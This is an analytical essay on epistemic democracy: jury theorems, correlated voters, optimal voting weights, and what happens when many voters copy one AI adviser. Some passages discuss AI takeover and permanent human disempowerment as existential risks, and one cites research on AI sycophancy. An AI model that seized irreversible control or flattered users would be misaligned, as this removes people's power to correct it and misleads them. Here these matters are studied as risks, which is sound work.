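# Do many deciders find better outcomes than a few? Epistemic democracy, distributed discovery and superintelligent advisers

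## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy is justified at least partly because it tends to reach good or correct decisions. ("Epistemic" means concerned with knowledge.) Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, traces the idea to a passage in Aristotle's *Politics* that compares the judgement of the many to a feast with many contributors, though scholars dispute whether Aristotle himself believed it. For most of that history, the alternative was rule by a few capable people. An AI system that judged public questions more reliably than any person, or than everyone together, would be a new alternative. This possibility matters most to people who judge humanity's future only by how good its outcomes are. They don't value voting for its own sake, so they have reason to want many people to hold power only if many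 deciders find better outcomes than a few.

### A prosperous world without a vote

In a hypothetical world, everyone is healthy, rich and safe, and one AI system makes every collective decision, such as how much to tax, which diseases to study first, where cities may grow and whether to settle other planets. People still choose their friends, work and hobbies, but nobody can overrule or replace the system. In a second world, a committee of twelve people holds the same power and governs just as well. If only outcomes count, has the rest of humanity lost anything of value in this second world?

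Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come close to describing this world. They list permanent human disempowerment beside extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and note that it could happen while people remain numerous and materially prosperous. Delegation alone does not count, because people who delegate can keep the power to change a system's aims, replace it or take the decision back. The loss of influence has to be extensive and permanent, with no realistic way to restore it. They add that calling even such a loss existential requires a value judgement about which forms of influence matter. The imagined world meets the factual conditions by stipulation, so only the value judgement is open to dispute.

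That argument usually starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Ord also counts an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". The prosperous world holds a great deal of value, so it isn't a dystopia of that kind, but whether it is a catastrophe depends on what "potential" means.

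### Two readings of humanity's potential

Ord deliberately left the word loosely defined. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) reproduces the footnote in which Ord suggests it could mean either the value of the best future still open to us or the expected value of the future if we followed the best possible policy. (Expected value is the average across possible futures, weighted by their probability.) Carlsmith sees a problem with "open", because a splendid future stays open under a future AI ruler that could choose it, even when there is almost no chance that it will.

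Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, presses the same point with an example. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and there is a 1% chance that anyone ever overthrows it. The best future is still possible, so potential in the "best open future" sense has not fallen, yet the takeover is surely a catastrophe. She also rejects the "best policy" option: many of the disasters people worry about are disasters precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy. What remains, she concludes, is plain expected value. Slightly simplified, her test for whether an event C is an existential catastrophe is

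E(V) − E_C(V) > α × (E(V) − E_X(V))

where V is the value of the future, E(V) is its expected value before the event, E_C(V) is the expected value on the supposition that C happens, and E_X(V) is the same for immediate, painless extinction. The fraction α is large but somewhat arbitrary; Greaves suggests that anything from 50% to 90% would be reasonable.

We can apply the test to the prosperous world with invented numbers. Suppose the expected value of the future is 100, the value of extinction is 0 and α is one half. If people hand all decisions to an AI system that governs as well as they would have, the expected value stays at 100, and a better system raises it. Neither handover is a catastrophe. But suppose there is a 60% chance that the system's aims later turn out to be worthless and the handover can't be reversed, and a 40% chance that all goes well. The expected value then drops to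 40, and the handover is a catastrophe on the day it happens, even if the next fifty years are pleasant. The formula has no term for who decides, so who decides can matter only by changing the probabilities.

On this outcome-centred reading, humanity's potential is how good its future could be, whoever brings that about. Greaves takes the reading far enough to allow, in a footnote, that takeover by an AI without feelings, together with human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then created many beings with very good lives.

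On the process-centred reading, humanity fulfils its potential only if its own choices bring the future about. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) leans this way. It describes an economy in which people keep significant wealth while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. It calls the result "an enormous loss of human potential", even if quality of life never falls below its present level, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends it chose. Someone who cares only about outcomes could also object to this scenario, since nearly all economic activity in it ends up serving goals irrelevant to humans.

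Ord's text gives some support to both. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes a passage in which he describes potential as what humanity can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human", which sounds like a condition on process. Yet Ord says he focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons and can push the world toward what is best. On that account, human choice matters because of the outcomes it leads to, and other moral agents might bring about the same outcomes. The essay's gloss on the definition combines the two by describing potential as the capacity of humanity or its descendants to cause morally valuable outcomes. Convergence Analysis accepts the odd consequence that an existential catastrophe might in theory not be bad at all if unrelated moral agents would fill the universe with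 value anyway.

Carlsmith's position is harder to classify. He grants that disempowerment would do much less harm if the AI systems that took over had good aims, and he denies that humans have some deep right to rule over the systems they build. He writes that sharing power with AI may even be the right path, but that it should be "a path we chose, on purpose". His reason is partly about outcomes, because he thinks humanity does not yet understand what is at stake and needs time to choose wisely.

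Someone who holds the process-centred reading can object to the AI ruler without evidence about the wisdom of crowds. Because the committee of twelve is human, objecting to it requires the further premise that the choices must be those of most people, not just some. On the outcome-centred reading, the AI ruler and the committee raise the same question, which is partly factual. Both make us ask whether broad choice, where many people hold the power to decide, leads to better futures than narrow choice. The arguments from errors, diversity and scattered knowledge are meant for people who hold this second reading.

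### A standard outside the vote

Epistocracy, the rival of epistemic democracy, gives power to those who seem most likely to decide correctly. John Stuart Mill proposed a partial version in 1861. As Schwartzberg recounts, he wanted nearly every literate adult to vote but proposed extra votes for members of the educated professions, university graduates and people who passed an examination. In an AI epistocracy, the ruler is an AI system.

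In *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, Hannon sorts the positions by two claims. The normative claim is that democratic procedures need epistemic value to be legitimate, and the descriptive claim is that they have it. Epistemic democrats accept both. Someone who accepts the normative claim but denies the descriptive one has a reason to favour epistocracy. Proceduralists deny the normative claim and base democracy's legitimacy on fairness and equal respect, whatever decisions result. Someone who cares only about outcomes cannot be a proceduralist, so for them the dispute is entirely about the descriptive claim. But an electorate that is right 70% of the time has epistemic value and still decides less well than a ruler who is right 90% of the time, so to favour democracy they need a stronger claim than Hannon's, that it decides better than the alternatives.

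Epistemic democrats and epistocrats both assume that some decisions are better or worse by a standard independent of the voting procedure. A criminal trial is the clearest case, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, however the jurors vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) generalises this to any decision that can be correct or incorrect, and Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the "main metaphysical assumption" of the mathematics. The philosopher David Estlund argues that most people already assume something like this standard. Tossing a coin between two bills treats all citizens equally, he reasons, so anyone who prefers a vote must expect it to choose better. A proceduralist can reply that a vote, unlike a coin, gives each citizen some influence over the result.

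Many critics think politics has no such standard, or has one only for a narrow range of questions. Schwartzberg asks what a correct answer about welfare policy would be. One voter may want to know which bill will lift the most people out of poverty, and another which bill will do the most to reduce fraud. Both questions have answers, but a disagreement over which one matters more is about ends, and such disagreements may make up most of democratic politics. The pragmatists Jack Knight and James Johnson hold that in most political disputes there is no fact "waiting to be discovered".

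One reply is that people's preferences can supply the standard. Suppose a town must choose between a library and a swimming pool. If the library would satisfy the residents more over the next twenty years, then it is the right answer by that standard, and a hurried, badly informed vote could miss it. Schwartzberg reports that Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn defended a similar view in 1986, arguing that a vote is evidence of what the people want but does not determine what they want. They were answering William Riker, who had argued that the results of votes are too unstable and ambiguous for talk of a popular will to make sense. Riker's worry still has some force, because a vote cannot be evidence of what the residents want as a group when their wishes do not add up to a coherent ranking.

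A prior social agreement can also supply the standard for judging outcomes. Elizabeth Anderson's example is a law against pollution. Citizens decide through democratic procedures that pollution is a public concern and how much it matters compared with other things. They can then judge the law by whether it reduces pollution to an acceptable level at an acceptable cost. This approach covers a lot of ordinary legislation, but it leaves the choice of ends to whoever makes the agreement.

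The objection has less force against the outcome-centred reader than against most epistemic democrats. A reader who judges the future by how good it is already believes that some futures are better than others, and that belief supplies a standard. But the reader may have no way to tell how well a given procedure meets it. Sean Ingham argues that any convincing case for the reliability of democracy must presuppose answers to divisive political questions. One response Hannon offers is calibration, which means checking how a procedure performs where nearly everyone agrees on the right answer, then extrapolating to the contested cases. That is reasonable only if the contested cases resemble the uncontested ones, and they may not.

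The premise that a question has a correct answer creates a problem for epistemic democrats. Fabienne Peter, whose argument Hannon sets out, imagines a town deciding whether to build a bridge when the only issue is whether it would stand. The town engineer can tell, so polling the residents would be pointless and perhaps dangerous. Peter says the epistemic case for democracy fails once there is a correct answer and somebody known to be good at finding it. An epistemic democrat therefore has to show that no such expert is available on most public questions, or that the expert would do even better with the public's help.

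### Three arguments for the many

The first argument is that when many people judge the same question and their mistakes do not all lean the same way, the mistakes cancel out and the majority is right more often than its typical member. The Marquis de Condorcet turned this argument into a theorem in 1785.

Another argument is based on cognitive diversity, the differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. Lu Hong and Scott Page used a mathematical model to argue that a mixed group may get further than a group of the best individuals, because people who search differently get stuck in different places.

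The last argument, which the economist Friedrich Hayek made famous, is that knowledge is dispersed. Many people each hold some of the facts needed for a good decision. Some of this knowledge is tacit, which means that people can use it but can hardly put it into words.

### Informing, advising and deciding

All three arguments give many people a role, but that role can be to inform, advise or decide. People inform a decision when they supply facts, estimates or reports of what they want. They advise when they recommend an option. They decide when they hold a decision right, the recognised power to settle the question. In 1906 some 800 visitors to an English livestock fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their combined guesses came within a pound of the true weight. The visitors supplied estimates, but this gave them no right to decide what happened to the ox.

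Real and proposed institutions divide these roles in different ways. Mill wanted a representative assembly to air the opinions of the whole nation, but he thought its members unfit to draft laws and reserved that task for a small trained body under the assembly's control. Josiah Ober, a historian of Athenian democracy, has proposed something close to the reverse, in which experts weigh and rank the options and ordinary citizens pass judgement on them. Schwartzberg describes both schemes. In the prosperous world, the AI system might consult everyone on Earth every morning, so that billions of people would inform its decisions without making any of them.

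An argument for having many informants does not by itself justify having many advisers, let alone many deciders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems cover both a scientific commission whose beliefs serve as advice and one that takes actions, such as setting a budget. If a majority of a million people is nearly always right, a dictator can poll them and act on the answer. The dictator's subjects then get every benefit of individual errors cancelling out, without any transfer of power. A ruler could likewise hire a varied staff to search for solutions, and could try to collect scattered knowledge through surveys and sensors.

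The outcome-centred reader needs a further premise, about what happens when the many lack power, to conclude that the many should decide and not only inform. People may answer a question less carefully or less honestly when their answers don't determine the decision. Some tacit knowledge may be usable only when the person who has it acts on it directly. A ruler may also ignore good information when it is unwelcome. Anderson stresses the value of dissent after a decision and of periodic elections, through which voters can reverse a mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki add that formal authority can persist after effective influence has gone. A parliament that approves whatever its AI adviser recommends, because its members no longer know how to do anything else, has formal authority but no effective influence.

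## What the jury theorems prove about large groups

Condorcet's theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote when exactly one option is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same competence p (the probability of choosing correctly), which is greater than one half, and that voters are independent, so knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is. The group must also have an odd number of members, to avoid ties. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet used the model to argue that wider participation makes a correct decision more likely.

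### Why the majority beats its members

The majority's accuracy approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers. Each vote is like the toss of a coin that lands "correct" with probability p. As the number of votes n grows, the typical distance between the share of correct votes and p shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Since p is above one half, the share of correct votes in a large group is almost always above one half too, so the majority is correct.

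It takes a separate argument to show that accuracy rises along the way. Start with n = 2m + 1 voters and add two more. The newcomers change the result only if the existing majority hangs on a single vote. They turn a wrong majority into a right one if m of the original voters were right and both newcomers are right. They do the reverse if m + 1 were right and both newcomers are wrong. The net gain in accuracy is

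C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) × (2p − 1)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. The gain is positive whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which takes accuracy from 60% to 64.8%.

The probability that the majority is right rises quickly as voters are added. If each voter is right with probability 0.55, the majority is right with probability 0.84 among 101 voters and 0.999 among 1,001. If each is right with probability 0.51, 10,001 voters reach 0.98. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives a figure of about 0.99999999987 for 100,000 such voters. Modern democracies usually have much larger electorates, so if the premises held, national referendums on factual questions would practically never go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that theorems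 with this conclusion may work best as arguments against their own premises.

### Secret votes and common causes

Independence is the weaker premise, and a secret ballot does not guarantee it. Secrecy stops voters from copying one another's votes, but their judgements may still have common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists can't talk to each other, but they all read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the panel will make the same mistake. A shared theory of credit markets or weather that gives everyone a headache could have the same effect. An opinion leader, a source whose judgement each voter copies with some probability, is also a common cause.

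Common causes, such as shared evidence, usually make people right or wrong together. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, gives the extreme case of learning that 99 out of 100 voters got a question wrong. We would suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the last voter to be wrong too. If the votes were independent, the 99 errors would not change our estimate of the last voter's chance of being right.

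One repair is to hold the common causes fixed. Across cases where the economists face exactly the same figures, theories and weather, their votes differ only for private reasons, such as how well each slept, which are plausibly independent. The conditional jury theorem assumes only this weaker kind of independence and still yields both of Condorcet's conclusions. But it requires a stronger assumption about competence, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong under every possible combination of common causes, not just on average.

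Dietrich argues that no single way of describing the situation justifies both premises. Across all criminal trials, judges are plausibly right more often than not, but their verdicts are correlated because some trials have misleading evidence and others don't. Within one trial, given its particular evidence, the verdicts are plausibly independent, but if an innocent defendant has confessed to protect the real murderer, most judges will get it wrong. Nobody can check for this beforehand, because knowing that the evidence is misleading requires already knowing the right answer.

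### The cap on accuracy

Dietrich and Spiekermann escape the dilemma by asking for less competence. Their competence-sensitive theorem keeps the common causes fixed but lets voters be worse than a coin on some questions, provided that high competence is more common than low. Let c be the voters' competence on the question they happen to face, which is the same for all of them. For every positive ε, c must equal ½ + ε at least as often as it equals ½ − ε. Under these premises larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches

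Pr(c > ½) + ½ × Pr(c = ½)

As a group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the shared evidence and other common causes point the right way, plus half the probability that they are neutral. A huge electorate therefore gets easy questions right, where these causes point the right way, and misleading questions wrong, where they point the wrong way. On neutral questions, it has a 50% chance of being right.

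Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.6 in 90% of cases and 0.4 in the other 10%, where the evidence is misleading. A single voter is then right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. Let M be the probability that a majority is right in a normal case. By symmetry, the probability in a misleading case is 1 − M, so overall accuracy is 0.9M + 0.1(1 − M) = 0.1 + 0.8M. As the group grows, M approaches 1 and overall accuracy rises towards 90% but never exceeds it. The table compares this group with one whose members are also right 58% of the time but are fully independent.

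| Voters | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy with common causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 101 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 1,001 | above 0.999999 | 0.90 |

At eleven voters the two groups are almost impossible to tell apart, so we can't infer much from a small committee's record about how a large electorate would do. When votes share common causes, the first few hundred voters provide nearly all of the benefit. Going from 101 voters to a hundred million adds less than two percentage points.

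The cap can also be much lower. In one distribution that Dietrich and Spiekermann plot, competence ranges from 0 to 1, and 65% of questions are easy, meaning a voter is more likely to be right than wrong. A single voter is right 57% of the time, and the majority of an unlimited number of voters is right only 65% of the time.

Even the claim that larger groups do better can fail if competence isn't high more often than low. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine voters who are right 99% of the time on easy questions and 49% of the time on difficult ones, with both kinds equally common. A single voter is right 74% of the time. A very large group is almost certain to get the easy questions right, but it is also almost certain to get the difficult ones wrong, because each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The group's accuracy therefore approaches 50%, and is already about 51% with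 10,001 voters.

Once there is a cap, improving what voters know matters more than adding voters. In the 90% example, halving the share of misleading cases raises the cap to 95%, while higher turnout can't raise it at all. Dietrich and Spiekermann use this to defend education and public discussion, which seem unnecessary in Condorcet's version because a large enough crowd is infallible without them. Discussion gives people more shared sources, but these count among the common causes that the theorem holds fixed, so they don't violate its premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion can be expected to improve judgement in most cases, though it sometimes spreads misleading evidence or sets off a cascade of copied opinions.

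Large numbers might still bring near-certainty in one kind of case, where each person adds new evidence instead of reinterpreting old evidence. An example is a thousand doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. Even then, some peculiarity of the patient's body could distort all the tests. Political questions are further from this ideal, since most voters interpret a limited set of public facts.

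### Correlation that fades as the group grows

Some correlation is harmless. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large group still converges on the correct answer if the average covariance between voters' errors shrinks to zero as the population grows. (Covariance measures how far two people's errors go in the same direction.) The reason is visible in the formula for the variance of the group's average error:

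σ/n + (1 − 1/n) × κ

σ is the average variance of a single voter's error, and κ is the average covariance between two voters' errors. As n grows, the σ term disappears whatever the voters are like, but the κ term remains unless κ also goes to zero. The result also requires that each person's vote point to the right answer on average. It applies to many voting rules besides majority rule.

In a very large group, then, whether the correlation between voters fades as the group grows matters much more than how strong it is. In the 90% example, the correlation between any two voters' being right is only about 0.015, which a survey could easily miss. But because it is the same for every pair, however many voters there are, the majority's chance of being right stays at 90% even with a hundred million voters.

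Correlation does fade if people mostly influence their friends and neighbours. Pivato shows that convergence still holds when only people linked in a social network are correlated, so long as the average number of links grows more slowly than the population. Some networks in which a few people have enormous followings meet this condition. Convergence also holds after a simple form of discussion, in which everyone moves towards a weighted average of other people's opinions, if no one's total influence exceeds a fixed limit.

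Real electorates probably do not meet these conditions, as Pivato acknowledges. Most people get their news from a few independent sources and seek out people who already agree with them. Many errors also come from habits of mind that nearly everyone shares, such as worrying too much about terrorism and too little about antibiotic-resistant bacteria, so a larger population does not reduce these errors.

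### Unequal competence and the best voting weights

So far all voters in a group have been equally competent. When they are not, adding people can make the group less accurate. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. Their majority vote is right 79% of the time, so the best member would do better alone. If the best member instead votes with a hundred people who are each independently right 50% of the time, the majority is right only 53% of the time, because the one informed vote matters only when the other hundred split evenly. Numbers can make up for low competence, but it takes about forty independent voters who are each right 60% of the time to match one person who is right 90% of the time.

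Giving people unequal votes removes this problem. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman also gave them in 1984. A voter with competence p should have the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose both options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A vote for option A by someone with competence p multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for option B divides the odds by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is to give each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)) and pick the option with the larger total. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, so one vote from the first counts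 for slightly more than five from people like the second. Someone who is right half the time gets zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because their vote is evidence for the other option.

Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, gives an example with five voters, two of whom are each right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the stronger voters alone, but a suitably weighted majority is right 92.7% of the time. In the weighted vote, the three weaker voters help by breaking the tie when the two stronger ones disagree.

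With the right weights, adding an independent voter who is right more often than a coin flip never makes the group less accurate, so there is no longer a reason to exclude such people. Shapley and Grofman thought that the formula had "considerable general importance for democratic theory". But it supports something closer to Mill's extra votes for the educated than to one person, one vote. The weights are also best only if voters are independent. Five experts who trained at the same school and read the same journals may deserve little more weight together than one of them alone.

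### When nobody knows who is competent

Using the weights requires knowing each voter's competence, and usually nobody does. This gives someone who cares mainly about outcomes a reason to include everyone on equal terms. In the example with one good judge and a hundred coin-tossers, someone who cannot tell them apart and picks an adviser at random will get the right answer 50.4% of the time. The majority gets it 53% of the time, which is still poor, but no better method is available without further information.

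The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general version of this argument. If the person designing an institution has no information that distinguishes one voter from another, then, with one further assumption, the designer is entitled to expect a larger group to be more reliable than a smaller one, though still not infallible. The group's true accuracy may be different. Stand-ins for competence, such as a university degree, can also mislead. People without a degree may judge a question as well as graduates or better, so excluding them could lower the group's accuracy. David Estlund's case against epistocracy also rests on the difficulty of establishing who is competent.

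The argument for equal weights gets weaker the more we know about who judges well. Weather forecasters and doctors making diagnoses have track records, and anyone who can consult those records has no reason to weight every opinion equally. The same problem affects the "miracle of aggregation", a popular variant of Condorcet's theorem in which a small informed minority decides the vote because everyone else's errors cancel out. If 10,000 people vote by tossing coins and 200 others know the answer, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But any one of the 200 would be right every time, so the majority vote is useful only when nobody can tell who they are.

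### How often the premises hold

Before we have any evidence about the voters, how likely is it that a majority's accuracy will approach 1 as the group grows, as in Condorcet's theorem? Romaniega Sancho studies this question with a model in which voters still decide independently, but each voter's chance of being right is drawn at random from some distribution between 0 and 1. If the average of that distribution is above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 with probability 1. If the average is below one half, accuracy approaches 0. If it is exactly one half, which Romaniega Sancho takes to be the neutral starting point, the probability that accuracy approaches 1 is zero.

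In the neutral case, an electorate will usually have either a surplus or a shortage of competence by chance. This imbalance typically grows only in proportion to √n, as does the random scatter in the votes, so it never comes to dominate. If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the majority's chance of being right lies between 24% and 76% in about two thirds of electorates, however many people vote.

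How much this counts against democracy depends on whether one half is the right starting assumption for average competence. Any evidence that average competence is even slightly higher, say 0.501, moves the probability of success from zero to one. Dietrich gives a reason to expect such evidence. Across a broad range of questions, being wrong more often than right is unstable, because anyone who noticed it could do better by voting against their own opinion. Romaniega Sancho replies that people seldom notice, because they tend to overestimate how often they are right, and that few would reverse their vote even if they did. Dietrich seems right about questions on which people later find out whether they were wrong, but the reply is stronger for the many political questions on which they never do.

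Romaniega Sancho's remedy is to give everyone at least one full vote and extra votes to those who seem more competent. Accuracy then approaches 1 even in mostly incompetent electorates, as long as some voters are more accurate than a coin flip and the extra votes track competence closely enough. Goodin and Spiekermann, in *An epistemic theory of democracy*, defend a more hopeful view. They reinterpret independence and competence so that jury theorems apply to more real situations, and ask which combination of political institutions would make the best use of the theorems.

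### Large groups or democracy

The voters in these theorems need not be citizens. Pivato applies his result first to large committees of experts on science, medicine and engineering, and then, more cautiously, to mass democracy. Under Condorcet's premises, a majority of eleven people who are each right 90% of the time is correct with probability 0.9997, slightly higher than for a majority of 1,001 people who are each right 55% of the time. An epistocrat can therefore accept the theorem and still argue for a well-chosen committee. A random sample of a few thousand citizens would also do practically as well as the whole electorate, so the theorem gives almost no reason to extend the vote from thousands to millions.

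Democrats can draw a better argument from the cap on accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts are right 90% of the time in 85% of cases but share a theory that makes them wrong 90% of the time in the rest. Each expert is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote among experts is right at most 85% of the time, however many vote. The ordinary voters in the earlier example were individually right only 58% of the time, but a majority vote among 101 of them was right 88% of the time. A crowd of mediocre judges can therefore beat any number of good ones if the good ones are misled together more often. That is plausible in a profession with one dominant theory, but much less so where mistakes quickly become obvious, as in engineering.

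Even then, a ruler could poll the crowd without letting it decide. Having the power to decide may make people answer with more care, but voting theory suggests that it can also make their votes less informative. Suppose a juror on a panel of nine believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight are split four to four. In that case four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, so perhaps she should vote to acquit against her own judgement. If everyone reasoned this way, the votes would carry no information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably few people vote like this, because in a large electorate the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight wish to be honest outweighs it.

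Pivato points out that this small chance gives a voter who trusts the crowd to be right little reason to study the question, and that if enough people think this way, the crowd stops being reliable. He suggests that voters may need a personal incentive to be right, and notes that the people who guessed the weight of the ox in 1906 had entered a betting pool rather than voted in a referendum. A ruler who polls a few thousand people and pays them for accuracy might get more careful answers than an election does.

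## What the theorems imply when voters share an AI adviser

If millions of voters consult the same AI adviser, it becomes a common cause of their votes. Jury theory's opinion-leader model, developed with lobbyists and pundits in mind, covers this situation. The leader is right with probability q. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right with probability p > ½. Voters form their own judgements independently and decide independently whether to copy. Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced the model in 1989 with a leader no better than the voters. In *Courts of many minds* (2012), Spiekermann and Goodin let the leader be better or worse than the voters and found the point at which Condorcet's conclusion fails.

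### How much copying a large group can survive

When the adviser is right, copying adds correct votes. When the adviser is wrong, every copied vote is wrong too, and the share of correct votes in a large group is about (1 − π)p. The group outvotes a mistaken adviser only if that share is above one half, which means

π < 1 − 1/(2p)

Below this threshold, a large group is almost always right, however bad the adviser is. Above it, the group is wrong whenever the adviser is, so its accuracy approaches q and extra voters don't improve it.

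| Competence of each voter (p) | Copying rate at the threshold | Correlation between two votes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| 0.55 | 9% | 0.008 |
| 0.60 | 17% | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 44% | 0.20 |

The last column uses a result from *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) that the correlation between two votes is π² when leader and voters are equally competent. A better adviser causes even less correlation, because an adviser who is nearly always right adds little shared variation to the votes. Suppose voters who are right 60% of the time on their own each have a 20% chance of copying an adviser who is right 95% of the time. A large electorate is then right only when the adviser is, yet Karge's general formula gives a correlation of only about 0.009 between any two votes.

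*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) extends the threshold to votes with more than two options. Let Δp be the margin by which an average voter, when not copying, is more likely to support the correct option than any wrong one. Large groups are sure to succeed if π < Δp/(Δp + 1). With two options, Δp equals 2p − 1, which gives the same threshold as before. In one example, 500,000 voters are each right 50.5% of the time. If they vote independently, the group almost never chooses wrongly. If each copies an equally competent leader 1% of the time, the group accuracy that the theorem can guarantee drops to about 50.6%.

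Karge also asks when a more diverse group beats a more able one. Diversity here means only that voters copy the leader less, which is narrower than the differences in problem-solving that Hong and Page had in mind. If one group's margin is higher by λ and the other group's copying rate is lower by ε, the diverse group does at least as well when

ε ≥ λ(1 − π)/(Δp + 1)

The formula comes from the case where the leader is always wrong. The correct option's expected lead per voter is then Δp(1 − π) − π. Raising the margin Δp by λ adds λ(1 − π) to this lead, and cutting the copying rate π by ε adds ε(Δp + 1). For voters who are right 75% of the time and copy 20% of the time, either raising competence to 80% or cutting copying to about 15% brings the share of correct votes to 64% when the leader is wrong. But when the leader is right, the more competent group does better, with 84% correct votes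 against 79%. The formula therefore overstates the value of diversity in a small group with a good adviser.

### Better advisers attract more copying

The model treats the copying rate as given, but people have more reason to copy an adviser who is usually right. *Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, 2022) analyses voters who know the leader's accuracy, q, and their own, p, and who each vote for the option more likely to be correct. When a voter's own judgement conflicts with the leader's, the odds that the leader is right are q(1 − p) to p(1 − q). These odds favour the leader whenever q is greater than p, so everyone follows. If each voter is right 60% of the time and the leader 61%, the electorate would copy the leader and be right 61% of the time instead of almost always.

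Cato and Inoue get a similar result when voters respond less sharply. They compare two leaders of an electorate whose members are each right 55% of the time on their own. One leader is right 80% of the time, and voters copy that leader 20% of the time, which is above the 9% threshold, so a large electorate is right 80% of the time. The other leader is right 60% of the time, but voters copy that leader only 5% of the time, so a large electorate is almost always right.

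Copying an adviser can reduce a group's accuracy by at most the adviser's own error rate. If the adviser is right 99.9% of the time, that is one decision in a thousand. The paradox is therefore more worrying when people trust a moderately good adviser than when they trust a vastly superhuman one.

Chatbots may fit the model even though they give different people different answers and tend to agree with whoever is asking. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice made people's choices converge, and more so when the AI raised objective facts. Such facts may well improve each person's judgement, but they also become shared evidence, which can mislead everyone at once if it is wrong.

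### A million voters against one adviser

If a million voters are each independently right 60% of the time and their shared adviser is right 95% of the time, the copying threshold is about 17%. When 10% of voters copy the adviser, 54% of votes are correct even when the adviser is wrong. Chance moves that share by only about a twentieth of a percentage point, so the majority is practically certain to be right. If another 100,000 voters copy the adviser, bringing the total to 20%, only 48% of votes are correct when the adviser is wrong, and the majority is right only 95% of the time.

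This comparison overstates the crowd's accuracy, because real voters share evidence, and Dietrich and Spiekermann showed that shared evidence caps a crowd's accuracy. Suppose the shared evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, each voter's own judgment is right only 40% of the time in those cases, and the adviser's errors are unrelated to the evidence. With 10% copying, at most 46% of votes are correct in a misleading case, so the electorate gets all of those cases wrong. Its accuracy falls to 90%, below the adviser's 95%. With 20% copying, the electorate follows the adviser. When the evidence is misleading but the adviser is right, 52% of votes are correct, and overall accuracy stays at 95%. In this example, heavy copying helps if the adviser is more accurate than the cap on the crowd, and hurts if it is less accurate.

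A moderate amount of copying can sometimes beat both. Suppose misleading evidence lowers competence only to 45% and 12% of voters copy the adviser. The copied votes then help produce a correct majority in misleading cases, while in normal cases the other voters still outvote the copiers when the adviser is wrong, so accuracy is 99.5%. But this works only if the copying rate is between about 9% and 17%, and nobody sets that rate or knows what it should be.

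An adviser that is accurate on average can also be unreliable in particular circumstances. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) studies voters who can delegate their votes to other voters before some public information arrives. Delegating may raise competence if the news goes one way and lower it if the news goes the other. People who commit to an AI adviser because of its overall record run the same risk.

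Crowds become useful again when there are several independent ones. Suppose two societies gathered their evidence separately, without consulting the adviser, and each is right 90% of the time. The best voting rule gives the adviser a weight of about 2.9 and each society about 2.2. One society cannot outweigh the adviser, so adding just one leaves accuracy at the adviser's 95%. Two societies that agree can outweigh it, so the best rule is a majority vote among the three, which is right 98.1% of the time. Adding two more such societies raises this to 99.4%. Doubling every society's population changes nothing, because it adds no independent sources.

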